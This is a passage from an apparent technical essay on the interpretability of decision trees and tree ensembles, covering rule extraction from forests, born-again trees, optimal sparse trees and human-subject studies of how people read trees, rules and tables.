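Here hard routing follows the likelier branch at each node but keeps all the weights, so the last two columns show how much accuracy is lost by committing to each decision, separately from any loss caused by dropping features. The loss is zero with ten classes and 3.3 percentage points with 200.

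Wan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In one survey, participants looked for the misclassified image among three. With the tree's path, minus its last step, 237 of 600 answers were correct. With saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a prediction most, 87 were. Guessing would produce about 200 correct answers, so the tree helped only a little and the maps seem to have misled people, though the researchers present the result as nearly a threefold improvement. About 37% of the tree's errors happened at the last step, which participants couldn't see.

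A second survey used very blurred images on which the tree and the original network disagreed. Each model was right on 30% of the images, but participants agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 answers and with the network in 167. Wan and colleagues count this as improved trust. By their own definition of interpretability, the result is worrying, because participants followed the tree much more often than its accuracy justified.

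### What one network can do to a tree

Recent papers disagree about whether trees that contain neural networks remain interpretable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) claims that they retain the interpretability of decision trees, while *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that some of them outperform boosted trees but lose interpretability.

The claim that these models stay interpretable is easiest to defend for networks that copy the structure of a tree. One layer computes the tests, the next identifies the leaf that the input reaches, and the last gives that leaf's prediction. *Editable XAI* (2026) builds such a network from a tree that a user has written. In *TreePIN$^{2}$* (2026), each test unit starts out responding to a single feature. But ordinary gradient descent can give other features weight too, so the network may not remain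 readable as a tree after training.

Trees with unrestricted neural networks in their leaves are at least as hard to explain as the networks themselves, for which all five questions about predictions are computationally hard. Putting a copy of any network that outputs yes or no in both leaves of a tree with one test produces a tree that makes exactly the same predictions as the network. A program that could quickly explain every such tree could therefore also quickly explain every such network.

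Using the network in only one leaf doesn't help, because the tree's test can ask about a new feature that the network ignores. When that feature has the value that leads to the network, questions about sufficient reasons for the tree include the same questions about the network. The other positions lead to the same result:

- In a test, the network's answer can lead directly to a yes-leaf or a no-leaf.
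- Before the tree, the network can produce one output, which a single test compares with a threshold.
- As a gate, the network can choose between a tree that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no.

All of these models have two leaves, however large the network is.

The argument concerns the worst case, and parts of a particular tree may remain easy to explain. If a loan applicant's path includes only ordinary tests and ends at an ordinary leaf, the features on that path are still a sufficient reason for the decision, even if there are networks elsewhere in the tree. Shortening that reason can be harder, because to drop a feature, a program may have to confirm that a network in another leaf would give the same prediction for everyone who could now reach it.

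### Networks that read one feature each

Designers can avoid the general hardness result by restricting the networks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* points to neural additive models, which use a separate network for each feature and add up the outputs. A reader can plot the output of the income network, for example, against income and see everything that network does, however complicated it is inside. The whole model is one curve per feature, like the boosted one-test trees discussed earlier.

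This restriction also makes some explanations easy to compute. A network that reads a single yes-or-no feature has only two possible outputs, so a neural additive model on such features is equivalent to a linear model. A program can therefore check a sufficient reason quickly. If a tree has these models in its leaves and tests one feature at a time, the program repeats the check at each leaf that can be reached with the fixed features.

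There can still be a lot to read, since a tree with eight such leaves and ten features has up to 80 curves. One-feature networks also can't express interactions between features within a leaf, so the tree has to capture them with its tests. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* suggests allowing more complicated functions in the tests but penalizing each interaction during training, so that the model uses one only when it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. This proposal has no experimental support.

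### Features with names

One-feature networks are little help with photographs, because a curve for one pixel is meaningless. Designers can instead have a network produce features with names people understand, such as "animal" or "distance to the gate", and let the tree test those. The tests are then easy to read, but the network's output may not match its name.

In neural-backed trees, Wan and colleagues name each group of classes with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. A group containing dogs and cats is named "mammal", the most specific category that covers both. The name comes from the classes below a node, but the node responds to whatever visual patterns separated those classes in training.

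Wan and colleagues treat the names as hypotheses and test them by collecting images of classes the model never saw in training and checking whether the node sends them to the correct side. For one tree trained on CIFAR10, the test named "animal or vehicle" sent 80 to 95% of new animals and vehicles the right way. A tree built on a smaller network was right 75% of the time on 71 other classes. Its test named "placental or vertebrate" was right only 55% of the time, little better than chance. That name also doesn't describe a real choice, since placental mammals are vertebrates.

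Some errors reveal what a node responds to. The model sent 88% of seashore pictures, which showed no vehicle, to a group that Wan and colleagues describe as vehicles with a blue background, and mostly to "ship" within that group. A reader who saw only the path would conclude that the model had detected a vehicle, when it had probably reacted to the water. Whether a node can be named also depends on the quality of the network, as a less accurate network grouped frogs, cats and airplanes together, and no specific name fits that group.

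*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) names the features before training the tree. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, proposes useful features for a video game and writes code to calculate them from the outlines of objects on the screen. For a skiing game, the features include the positions of the skier, the next gate and the closest tree. A small network then learns to reproduce the feature values from the raw image, and a hard decision tree tests one feature at a time.

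The researchers acknowledge that vision-language models hallucinate, and they supply object outlines and labelled examples to reduce the errors. The tree still tests the small network's estimates, such as the skier's position, and these can be wrong without the tree showing it. But positions are easier to verify than categories such as "animal", because anyone can measure them on the screen and compare them with the estimates. The comparison has to include unusual scenes, since the small network learned only from the scenes that came up while its training data were being collected.

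## Attempts to replace an ensemble with a small model

No small decision tree can compute the majority vote of 21 features, but a forest trained on real data may be much more repetitive than that example. If a small model can replace the forest, the forest's complexity was unnecessary. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend on whether the small model must agree with the forest on every possible input, agree with it on most inputs, or only predict the true outcomes as well as the forest does.

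### Selecting rules from a forest

Each path in a tree is a rule, and a forest of 100 trees contains thousands of them, many nearly identical. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, describes a procedure that turns them into a short list:

1. Collect the conditions along the paths and ignore the trees' own predictions. Give each set of conditions the most common outcome among all the training cases that meet it.
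2. Drop a condition if the rule's error hardly rises without it. With a tolerance of 5%, a rise from 10% to 10.4% is small enough, but a rise from 10% to 20% isn't.
3. Select a compact set of rules that don't repeat each other, with a penalty for long ones.
4. Put the rule with the lowest error first, remove the training cases it covers, and repeat with the remaining cases. Stop when no rule does better than always predicting their most common outcome.

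Deng tried this on an invented problem in which a coach picks 10 of 20 players, and the team wins if it includes exactly one of players 1 and 2. A forest trained on 100 games contained 1,835 different sets of conditions. The procedure reduced them to two rules and a default: the team wins if it has player 1 but not player 2, wins if it has player 2 but not player 1, and otherwise loses. This is the rule that generated the data, so the forest was far more complicated than the problem.

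On 20 public data sets, Deng compared the rule lists with single trees from a widely used program. The lists were significantly more accurate on 13 data sets and less accurate on five. For tic-tac-toe positions the error fell from 9.4% to 0.2%, while on a data set about horses it rose from 16.4% to 19.7%. Deng did not include the forests in the comparison, so the results show that forests are a good source of rules but not that the lists are as accurate as the forests.

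The more recent *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of replacing forests of 500 trees on 67 public data sets, and included the forests themselves in the comparison. On the 39 classification tasks, inTrees had the best average rank both for agreeing with the forest and for predicting the true classes. On the 28 tasks with numerical targets, it was among the worst predictors. Because these results are ranks, even the best method may still perform noticeably worse than the forest.

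### Whether the same rules come back

An engineer who adds a small batch of data, reruns the analysis and gets different rules has reason to distrust both sets. Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, therefore require an interpretable model to be stable as well as simple and accurate. Their method takes rules from a forest but selects them by how often they recur:

1. Allow each numerical feature only nine possible thresholds, which divide the training cases into ten equal groups. Different trees can then choose exactly the same split.
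2. Grow about ten times as many trees as usual, and count how many of them contain each path from the top to any node.
3. Keep the paths that occur in more than a chosen share of the trees, and remove rules that more frequent ones make redundant.
4. Average the outputs of the remaining rules.

For passengers on the Titanic, SIRUS produced seven rules. One gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of survival and everybody else 25%. But the model's prediction is the average of all seven outputs. For a first-class woman who paid more than £10.50 and had no parents or children aboard, the outputs are 74, 56, 95, 50, 35, 64 and 72%, which average 64%. Each rule is easy to read, but a reader who used only the one that seems to describe her best would think the model's prediction was 95%.

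To measure stability, Bénard and colleagues compare the rule lists A and B from two training samples:

$$S = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The researchers split each data set into ten parts, trained ten models, each on nine of the parts, and compared every pair. Two lists of six rules with four in common score 0.67. The table averages their published results over 19 data sets. Error in the table is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case below a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. RuleFit and node harvest are two other methods that select rules from ensembles and weight them.

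| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | | | 0.09 |
| RuleFit | 23 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Node harvest | 30 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| SIRUS | 16 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Single tree (CART) | 9 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

SIRUS closes about 60% of the accuracy gap between a single tree and a forest, and its rules recur far more often than those of the other methods. It did especially well on data from a semiconductor factory with 590 measurements per item. Its six rules had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.29 for a forest and 0.48 for a single tree, which was hardly better than guessing. On spam emails, however, its error was 0.07 and the forest's was 0.01.

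The stability test is lenient, because any two of the ten training sets share eight ninths of their cases. Entirely new data would probably change more of the rules. Bénard and colleagues prove that the lists from two independent samples become identical as the samples grow without limit, but the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Making a model more stable can also make it less accurate. *MOSS* (2025), which presents a method that optimises for both, reports that SIRUS is more stable than that method on regression tasks but much less accurate. According to Mairhöfer and colleagues, the main archive for the R programming language removed the packages for two older methods, inTrees and SIRUS, in January 2026 because of unresolved faults.

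### One tree that always agrees with the forest

A model built by rule selection may not behave like the forest. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) set the stricter goal of finding the smallest single tree that makes the same prediction as the forest for every possible input.

Their algorithm uses the fact that a forest's prediction can change only at a threshold that one of its trees uses. These thresholds cut the space of inputs into boxes, called cells, and the prediction is constant within each. Two features with three thresholds each make 16 cells. A region is any rectangular block of cells, and this small example has 100 of them. If Φ(R) is the smallest depth of a tree that reproduces the forest within region R, then Φ(R) = 0 when the forest predicts the same class throughout R, and otherwise

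$$\Phi(R) = \min_{\text{cuts of } R}\bigl(1 + \max(\Phi(R_{\text{left}}),\, \Phi(R_{\text{right}}))\bigr)$$

The program computes this for ever smaller regions and stores each answer, because different sequences of cuts often lead to the same region. This is called dynamic programming. The program can also skip many cuts. If the part to the left of a cut needs at least as deep a tree as the part to the right, moving the cut further right can't help, because it only enlarges the left part.

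Even so, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with nine thresholds each give about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and that even checking whether a given tree always agrees with the forest is NP-hard.

They tested the method on forests of ten trees with a depth of at most three, using six data sets on which such forests clearly beat a single tree:

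| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest identical tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of the forest | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 31 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO (credit risk) | 47 | 39 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 54 | 170 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
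| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 22 | 79.0% | 79.0% |

On COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, the single tree that makes the same predictions as the forest has fewer leaves than the forest, so the reader loses nothing by switching to it. On the other three data sets, the tree has 3 to 15 times as many leaves as the forest.

Pruning removes every split that has no training cases on one side. The pruning started from the identical trees with the smallest depth, which often have more leaves than necessary, so the pruned HTRU2 tree is slightly larger than the smallest identical one. For breast cancer, pruning reduced the tree from 2,279 leaves to 36. About 98% of the leaves therefore only copied the forest's predictions for inputs unlike any in the training data.

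Some of those inputs can't occur, such as a pregnant man. Others can, and on those the pruned tree may disagree with the forest, even though the two agree on every training case. If a bank wants a good model of its past applicants, the pruned tree is probably enough. An auditor who needs to know how the bank's forest would treat an unusual applicant needs the identical tree.

These forests were also much smaller than the ones people normally use. For larger problems, Vidal and colleagues offer a faster method. Its trees always agree with the forest but aren't the smallest possible. On the six data sets, they had about 20% more leaves on average than the smallest ones.

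### What a 95% faithful copy leaves out

Most replacements are approximate. A common method is to train a small tree to reproduce the forest's predictions. Researchers then report the small tree's fidelity, the share of test cases on which it agrees with the forest.

A small model with 95% fidelity to an ensemble can still explain very little. If a bank's forest approves 95% of applicants, a model that approves everybody is 95% faithful and explains none of the rejections. The disagreements can also fall mostly on one group, such as self-employed applicants, and the copy would then misrepresent the forest's decisions about them. For any one applicant, the bank can at least run both models and discard the copy's explanation if their predictions differ.

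A small model can make the same predictions as a forest but base them on different features. Suppose that applicants with high incomes nearly always have high savings. If the forest uses savings and the small model uses income, their predictions will agree for almost every applicant. But an applicant who asks whether saving more would help would get different answers from the two models, because savings affect only the forest's prediction.

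Mairhöfer and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing how the forests and their replacements use variables. On Deng's team problem, RuleFit's predictions agreed best with the forest's, but it used the variables quite differently. Another method, which picks the most typical tree out of the forest, often matched the forest's use of variables best but predicted poorly. In a simulation where only eight of 100 variables affected the outcome, the tree it picked had 671 splits and used all 92 irrelevant variables.

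A copy can also get the classes right and the probabilities wrong, an error that fidelity doesn't reveal. This matters to a bank that sets its own limit on acceptable risk, because it relies on those probabilities. If a rule covers five training cases that all repaid their loans, it will give a 100% chance of repayment. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) argues that searching through many rules makes this worse, because the search favours rules whose few cases look good by chance. Its method corrects the probabilities during the search. Compared with its predecessor, it reduced log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, by a median of 71.9% for random forests and 62.5% for boosted trees. It also produced almost 40% fewer rules, and the main tests found no difference in how well the two methods predicted classes.

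### Searching for the best small tree

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) against using imperfect copies of a black box at all. A copy that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, and any other copy is sometimes wrong about it. She proposed training a readable model on the data from the start.

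The usual way of growing a tree isn't ideal for this, because it picks whichever split looks best at the moment. It fails on Deng's team problem. Random teams win 10 times out of 19 whether or not they include player 1, and the same is true of every other player, so no first split looks better than any other except by chance. But a tree that tests player 1 and then player 2 makes no mistakes.

A program that searches for the best tree as a whole would find it. Such programs typically score trees as McTavish and colleagues did, by error rate plus a penalty per leaf. With their penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training cases. There are only 7,220 ways to choose the tests for a full tree of depth two on 20 yes-or-no features. For depth four there are about $5 \times 10^{18}$, but the best left-hand subtree doesn't depend on the right-hand one, so a program can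 search for them separately, which cuts the work to about 930,000 evaluations of a single split. Storing the results for groups of cases that come up repeatedly reduces the work further.

Searching for an optimal sparse tree is still slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* evaluated 16 interpretable methods, including one that finds optimal sparse trees, on 216 data sets and reports that the methods that optimise for sparsity took significantly longer to train. The tree found is also optimal only among trees built from the splits the program may consider. Many programs first turn each numerical feature into yes-or-no questions, and *ArborEnum* (2026) reports that using only a few of these questions can hide many good trees and even important features. It introduces an algorithm that works with the original numbers.

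The best tree may score only slightly better than others. The near-optimal trees that McTavish and colleagues collected form a Rashomon set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that finds the best tree and then lists the others in order of score until it reaches a chosen limit. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a faster approximation, whose running time grows at most in proportion to the number of trees in the set.

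These sets can be large. On the FICO credit data, *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) reports a set of 5,497 trees. Grouping the trees that made identical predictions leaves only 347 groups, which is consistent with McTavish and colleagues' finding about trees that differ only in layout. Trees from different groups still give different predictions for some applicants, although all the trees score about equally well. If the data changed slightly, a tree from another group could score best, so a more thorough search doesn't make the best tree stable.

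The reader can use the full set of near-best trees to judge how much to trust the best one. A feature that appears in every near-best tree has better support than one that appears only in the best. The bank can also choose a tree from the set for other reasons, such as avoiding a feature that loan officers consider unfair.

### Whether a readable model has to be less accurate

Breiman concluded that simplicity and accuracy generally conflict. Rudin disagrees about tabular data, where each column has a meaning, such as income or age. She argues that when such data is carefully prepared, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Part of her argument is that if the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as good as the best, contains a great many different models, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She doesn't claim this for every data set. Her simple models include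 rule lists and points scores as well as trees.

The FICO results fit her claim, since a pruned tree with 16 leaves was as accurate as the forest. But that forest had only ten shallow trees, so it was a weak comparison. *XNNTab* (2025) provides a harder test. It compares single trees and logistic regression (a linear model) with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on seven data sets. It reports macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 averaged over the classes. The better of the two simple models came within 0.03 of XGBoost on three data sets and within 0.05 on two more, but was behind by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. A single tree can be too big to read, so a tree small enough to follow might do worse.

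Models other than trees can also be readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that the best interpretable methods for predicting numbers were symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, and explainable boosting machines, which mainly add up one curve per feature.

The strongest recent evidence against Rudin comes from tabular foundation models. These large neural networks take a training table and new cases as input, and predict the missing outcomes without being retrained. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by the developers of one such model, claims the best results on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. On part of the benchmark, a version of the model that does extra computation scored 220 Elo points higher than a complex ensemble tuned for four hours, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 78% of direct comparisons. In a ranking of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026),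 another foundation model, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons.

These networks are much harder to read than a forest, so anyone who insists on a readable model today may give up more accuracy than in 2019. Win rates and Elo points don't show how much more, because they count wins regardless of their size. A model that was better by a tenth of a percentage point on every data set would win every comparison, and Rudin could still say that the difference was too small to matter. TabArena also tests few readable models. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists explainable boosting machines and logistic regression among the methods, but no single small tree.

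Some researchers try to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of such a network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data, with weights that a user can see. On 55 data sets, three versions of the modified network averaged between 82.79% and 82.88% accuracy, while a comparable network with an ordinary last step averaged 82.91% and an ensemble of the original model averaged 83.33%. The paper concludes that making the model interpretable barely reduces accuracy.

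But this is interpretability in a weaker sense than Rudin's. The network computes 512 numbers for each case and uses them to calculate how similar two cases are, which determines the weights. A rejected applicant could find out which past applicants counted most in her case, but not why the network rated them as similar to her.

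## Experiments with human readers

Methods that replace a forest with a small tree or a short rule list assume that people understand the small model better. The most direct test is to give people a model and an input and ask what the model will predict. Researchers have run this test with single trees, sets of rules, linear models and small neural networks. They have also measured how long people take, which models they prefer and how much they trust them. These measures don't always agree.

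### Running a model by hand

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education, and paid each of them $3.50. Each participant received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For each model, they first worked out its yes-or-no output for one input. Then the researchers slightly changed one value of the input and asked what the output would be.

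The models used two, three or five features named only by letters, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. Participants saw the tree as an ordinary diagram. The other two models came as worksheets that listed every multiplication and addition, with blanks for the intermediate results. For the "what if" question, participants could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in. They spent much less time on it, which suggests they reasoned from what they had already learned instead of running the whole model again.

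The researchers chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time, and so would answering that the small change made no difference. They analysed the 930 participants who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried:

| | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the model correctly | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Answered "what if" correctly | 77% | 62% | 54% |
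| Got both right | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Participants did best with the trees on both questions. The difference between logistic regression and the network was not significant when participants ran the models, possibly because the two worksheets looked so similar. It was significant on the "what if" question, where answers about the network were statistically no better than guesses.

The "what if" question is more informative for the two worksheet models, because a person can fill in a worksheet correctly without learning anything about the model. Among participants who ran the model correctly, 83% also answered the "what if" question correctly for the tree, 72% for logistic regression and 61% for the network. Participants evidently learned less about the network from running it correctly than they did about the tree.

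The network was about as small as a useful network can be, so it resembles the one in Lipton's claim that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. The paper describes one hidden layer of three units, although its printed worksheet for two features has two such layers and requires 18 multiplications. The trees had no depth limit, and the one drawn in the paper has a path of ten tests, yet people still did better with trees on average. This doesn't refute Lipton, who didn't say how deep the tree would have to be.

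Participants took noticeably longer to run the network than the other models, in some cases more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues think the participants may have kept going only because they feared losing their payment. The researchers also dropped a planned data set with ten features because people in a pilot study took too long. Even five features were close to the limit of what the researchers could ask of paid volunteers.

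### Operations and path length

To predict which models people will find hard, Slack and colleagues proposed the runtime operation count, the number of elementary steps a computer takes to run the model on a given input. In the tree they draw, the input that reaches a leaf at depth 5 requires 17 operations and the one that reaches a leaf at depth 10 requires 32. At each test, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has arrived at a leaf, and compares the value with the threshold. At the leaf it takes two more steps. Both examples therefore fit the formula

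$$\text{operations} = 3d + 2$$

where d is the number of tests on the input's path. For a tree, the operation count is simply path length in other units, and the rest of the tree doesn't affect it.

The count predicted performance well for trees. As it rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. For logistic regression and the network, people also took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy showed no clear trend. Slack and colleagues suggest that the counts for these models covered too small a range, or that some participants never understood the task and so added noise to the results.

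Comparing different kinds of model by their operation counts is harder to justify. Multiplying −218 by 0.2 and noticing that a box in a diagram is a leaf each count as one operation, but a person needs a calculator for the first and only a glance for the second. Slack and colleagues report that people consistently failed with the largest networks and suggest that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations. But participants saw no logistic regressions of that size, and no trees close to it. A tree goes above 100 operations only on a path of at least 33 tests. The problem may therefore have been the networks' arithmetic.

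*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports six more studies, with 150 people each. According to the summary by Slack and colleagues, participants used decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules, to predict outputs, verify given outputs and reason about changed inputs. The researchers made the decision sets more complex by lengthening them, by defining intermediate concepts that the rules then used, and by repeating conditions. More complexity made people slower, but the researchers found no significant connection between complexity and accuracy.

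The two results are compatible if people slow down to avoid mistakes. A reader with enough time can follow a long rule as reliably as a short one, up to some length, so the extra difficulty shows up only in response time. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show no effect of complexity. Under a deadline, the same readers would probably make more mistakes.

### What slows readers of a small tree

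An operation count leaves out the parts of a tree that an input doesn't pass through. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) tested whether those parts matter to readers by varying the number of leaves, the number of branches per test and the depth of the leaf a reader had to find. The 69 participants were students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists in Slovenia and Croatia, and 52 completed the whole survey. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds by features such as feathers or number of legs.

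| Task | What participants had to do | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Verify | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change, and which stay the same, to move an animal into another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Find a property that is rare within a class, such as being unable to fly among birds | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

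The explanation task took longer partly because it required more mouse clicks, but the differences in accuracy show that reading off a prediction is the easiest thing to do with a tree. A computer can easily find what would change a prediction, but when people tried it on trees with at most 11 leaves, they got about one answer in eight wrong.

The strongest influence on performance was what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a reader must find to answer the question. In the loan tree from the beginning, classifying an applicant with few late payments and a high income has a question depth of two, however many leaves the tree has elsewhere. For the classification task, the researchers compared questions that differed by one step in depth while the number of leaves and branches stayed the same. The deeper question took significantly longer in 13 of 18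 comparisons, and participants rated it significantly harder in 16. Depth did not affect accuracy in this task, because nearly all the answers were right. In the other tasks, accuracy tended to fall with depth, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Extra leaves also slowed people down, but only on non-trivial questions. Someone following a short path can ignore most of the tree, so removing leaves elsewhere may do little for a reader who checks individual decisions. Shortening the paths should help such a reader.

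These results support path length as a proxy for the effort of checking one decision, which is how Park and colleagues use it. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring a tree by a weighted sum of the depths of its leaves. If each leaf's weight is the share of cases that end there, this sum is the average path length. Their experiments used small trees so that the text would stay readable on a screen, and they argue that people rarely use large trees in practice. We therefore can't conclude from their results how the number of leaves affects people's understanding of a tree with hundreds of leaves.

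Experts also did better than students on the harder tasks. The two groups did equally well at verifying statements, but experts got 96% of the explanation questions right and students 83%. In the discovery task, experts scored 89% and students 64%. Piltaver and colleagues warn that studies which test only students could therefore give biased results.

Experience may also help to explain why their participants classified animals with 98% accuracy, while those of Slack and colleagues ran trees with only 77% accuracy, even though guessing was easier with only two possible answers. But the animal trees were also shallower and used familiar features, and participants had to answer a practice question correctly before each task. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most. Because accuracy varied so much between the studies, a claim that people can read small trees has to specify which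 people and which trees.

### Trees, tables and rules

The same predictions can appear as a tree, a table or a list of rules. A decision table puts the conditions in a grid, with one column for each combination and the prediction at the bottom. In a single-hit table, every case matches exactly one column. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared single-hit tables with trees and rules. As Piltaver and colleagues summarise the study, business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and decided whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' speed, accuracy and confidence in their answers, and the single-hit tables performed best.

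In a single-hit table, as in a tree, each case has exactly one place. Overlapping or ordered rules lack this property, which makes them harder for computers to explain, and the available experiments suggest that people have similar trouble with them.

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) tested how well 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could use a decision tree and a rule list, both of which approximated the same random forest for predicting diabetes. The tree had 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and was much larger than the rule list. The students answered five questions about each model, including how it classified a particular kind of patient and which patients a programme to stop smoking should target.

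The students were significantly more accurate with the tree on average, despite its size. The difference was especially large on a question about patients who take arthritis medication. To answer it from the rule list, students had to realise that only the first three lines could apply to these patients, and 65% did. In the tree, a single branch can separate these patients from everyone else, and 91% answered the corresponding question correctly.

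The same students compared a 15-node tree with a set of rules for balancing a pole on a cart, but the difference was not significant. In both comparisons, the researchers had to adapt the questions to fit each model, and they tested only one tree against one set or list of rules. The study therefore shows that a larger tree can be easier to use than a shorter rule list, but not how often this happens.

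A survey of opinions gave a similar result. In *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability* (2011), Allahyari and Lavesson asked 50 students to compare pairs of models. According to the summary by Piltaver and colleagues, the students considered trees more understandable than rules. They judged how understandable the models seemed, but the study did not test whether they could use them.

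### Whether size is the right thing to measure

Counting leaves or tests treats every test as equally easy to understand. In *Comprehensible Classification Models* (2014), the computer scientist Alex Freitas argued that size is a poor measure of comprehensibility, because specialists may find a larger tree with meaningful features easier to accept than a smaller one. For example, a loan officer might reject a three-leaf tree that tests only the last digit of the applicant's postcode, but accept a ten-leaf tree that tests income, savings and late payments. A very small tree can also look too simple to be credible.

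The experiments described so far neither confirm nor refute this. Slack and colleagues deliberately removed all meaning from the features, and the main tasks of Piltaver and colleagues used familiar animals throughout. So within each study, the features stayed about equally meaningful while people got slower as paths grew longer. Size can matter under those conditions and still be less important than meaning when both vary. The students in Allahyari and Lavesson's study tended to find larger models less understandable, so Freitas's argument is best read as a claim that size is insufficient rather than irrelevant.

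There is also some evidence that no single measure of size suits every problem. In a separate 2018 paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues searched for accurate trees and used experiments with people to decide which were most interpretable. According to Slack and colleagues, this procedure improved different measures, such as the number of nodes or the average path length, for different data sets.

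In the diabetes study, meaningful features helped a physician suggest an explanation for a surprising pattern in the tree. Patients over 50 with high cholesterol counted as low risk in one part of the tree if they had any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal infection of the nails. Bastani and colleagues showed this to the physician, who knew of no connection between these diagnoses and diabetes but suggested that the patients had simply seen a doctor recently, who may have advised them on how to reduce their risk. The data fitted this explanation. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, those with no previous doctor's visit had a higher risk than those with one.

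A hospital that acted on the tree without questioning it might stop preventive care for patients whose risk was low only because they were getting that care. The physician noticed the problem because the tests had medical names, which a node count doesn't reflect. The tree was useful because the physician didn't accept it. Acceptance and understanding are therefore different goals, and a specialist may easily accept a tree that matches their beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. This may have happened to Breiman's judge, who saw in a tree what he already thought about District N.

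### Reading an ensemble

None of the experiments above required anyone to read an ensemble. The students in the diabetes study came closest, since they answered questions about a tree that was a copy of a forest. Bastani and colleagues made the copy by generating artificial patients who would reach a given leaf, recording the forest's predictions for them, and using those predictions to choose the next split.

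What participants learned about the forest depends on how well the copy matched it. The researchers checked this for four of the five questions. The correct answers according to the tree matched the forest's on all four, and those according to the rule list matched on three. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed patients and false alarms. Readability is not evidence that a model is good, but it makes the model's faults easier to find.

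*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022) includes an experiment that used the trees of the ensembles themselves. The paper's visual tool, also called VisRuler, collects the decision paths from several random forests and boosted ensembles. It draws each path as a point, with similar paths close together, and lets the user filter the paths and compare the ranges of values they require. In an example with loan data, the user prefers a forest of 7 trees with 589 paths to a similar one of 18 trees with 1,483 paths, because the smaller forest will be easier to explore.

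Twelve researchers who regularly use machine learning tried the tool, four of whom had never worked with ensembles. They watched an 18-minute video and practised for five minutes. Then they used data on happiness in different countries to answer five multiple-choice questions with four options each:

| Question | Matched the expected answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature would you remove? | 12 of 12 | 2.0 min |
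| Which models perform well and consistently? | 9 of 12 | 4.0 min |
| How many test cases are in conflict and need human attention? | 9 of 12 | 2.6 min |
| Which features matter most for the happiest group of countries? | 12 of 12 | 6.2 min |
| Which feature has a low value and doesn't contribute to placing a certain country in that group? | 11 of 12 | 6.1 min |

An answer counted as correct if it matched the analysis that Chatzimparmpas and colleagues had made with the tool. The three people who chose a different model in the second question found five conflicts instead of three in the third. This wasn't a separate mistake, because the number of conflicts depends on which models one selects.

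The scores suggest that people with some training can explore hundreds of paths if a computer sorts and filters them. But the study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether a ranking of features or a short rule list would have worked just as well. Participants also didn't have to work out what an ensemble would predict, so the results don't conflict with the common view that people can't simulate a forest.

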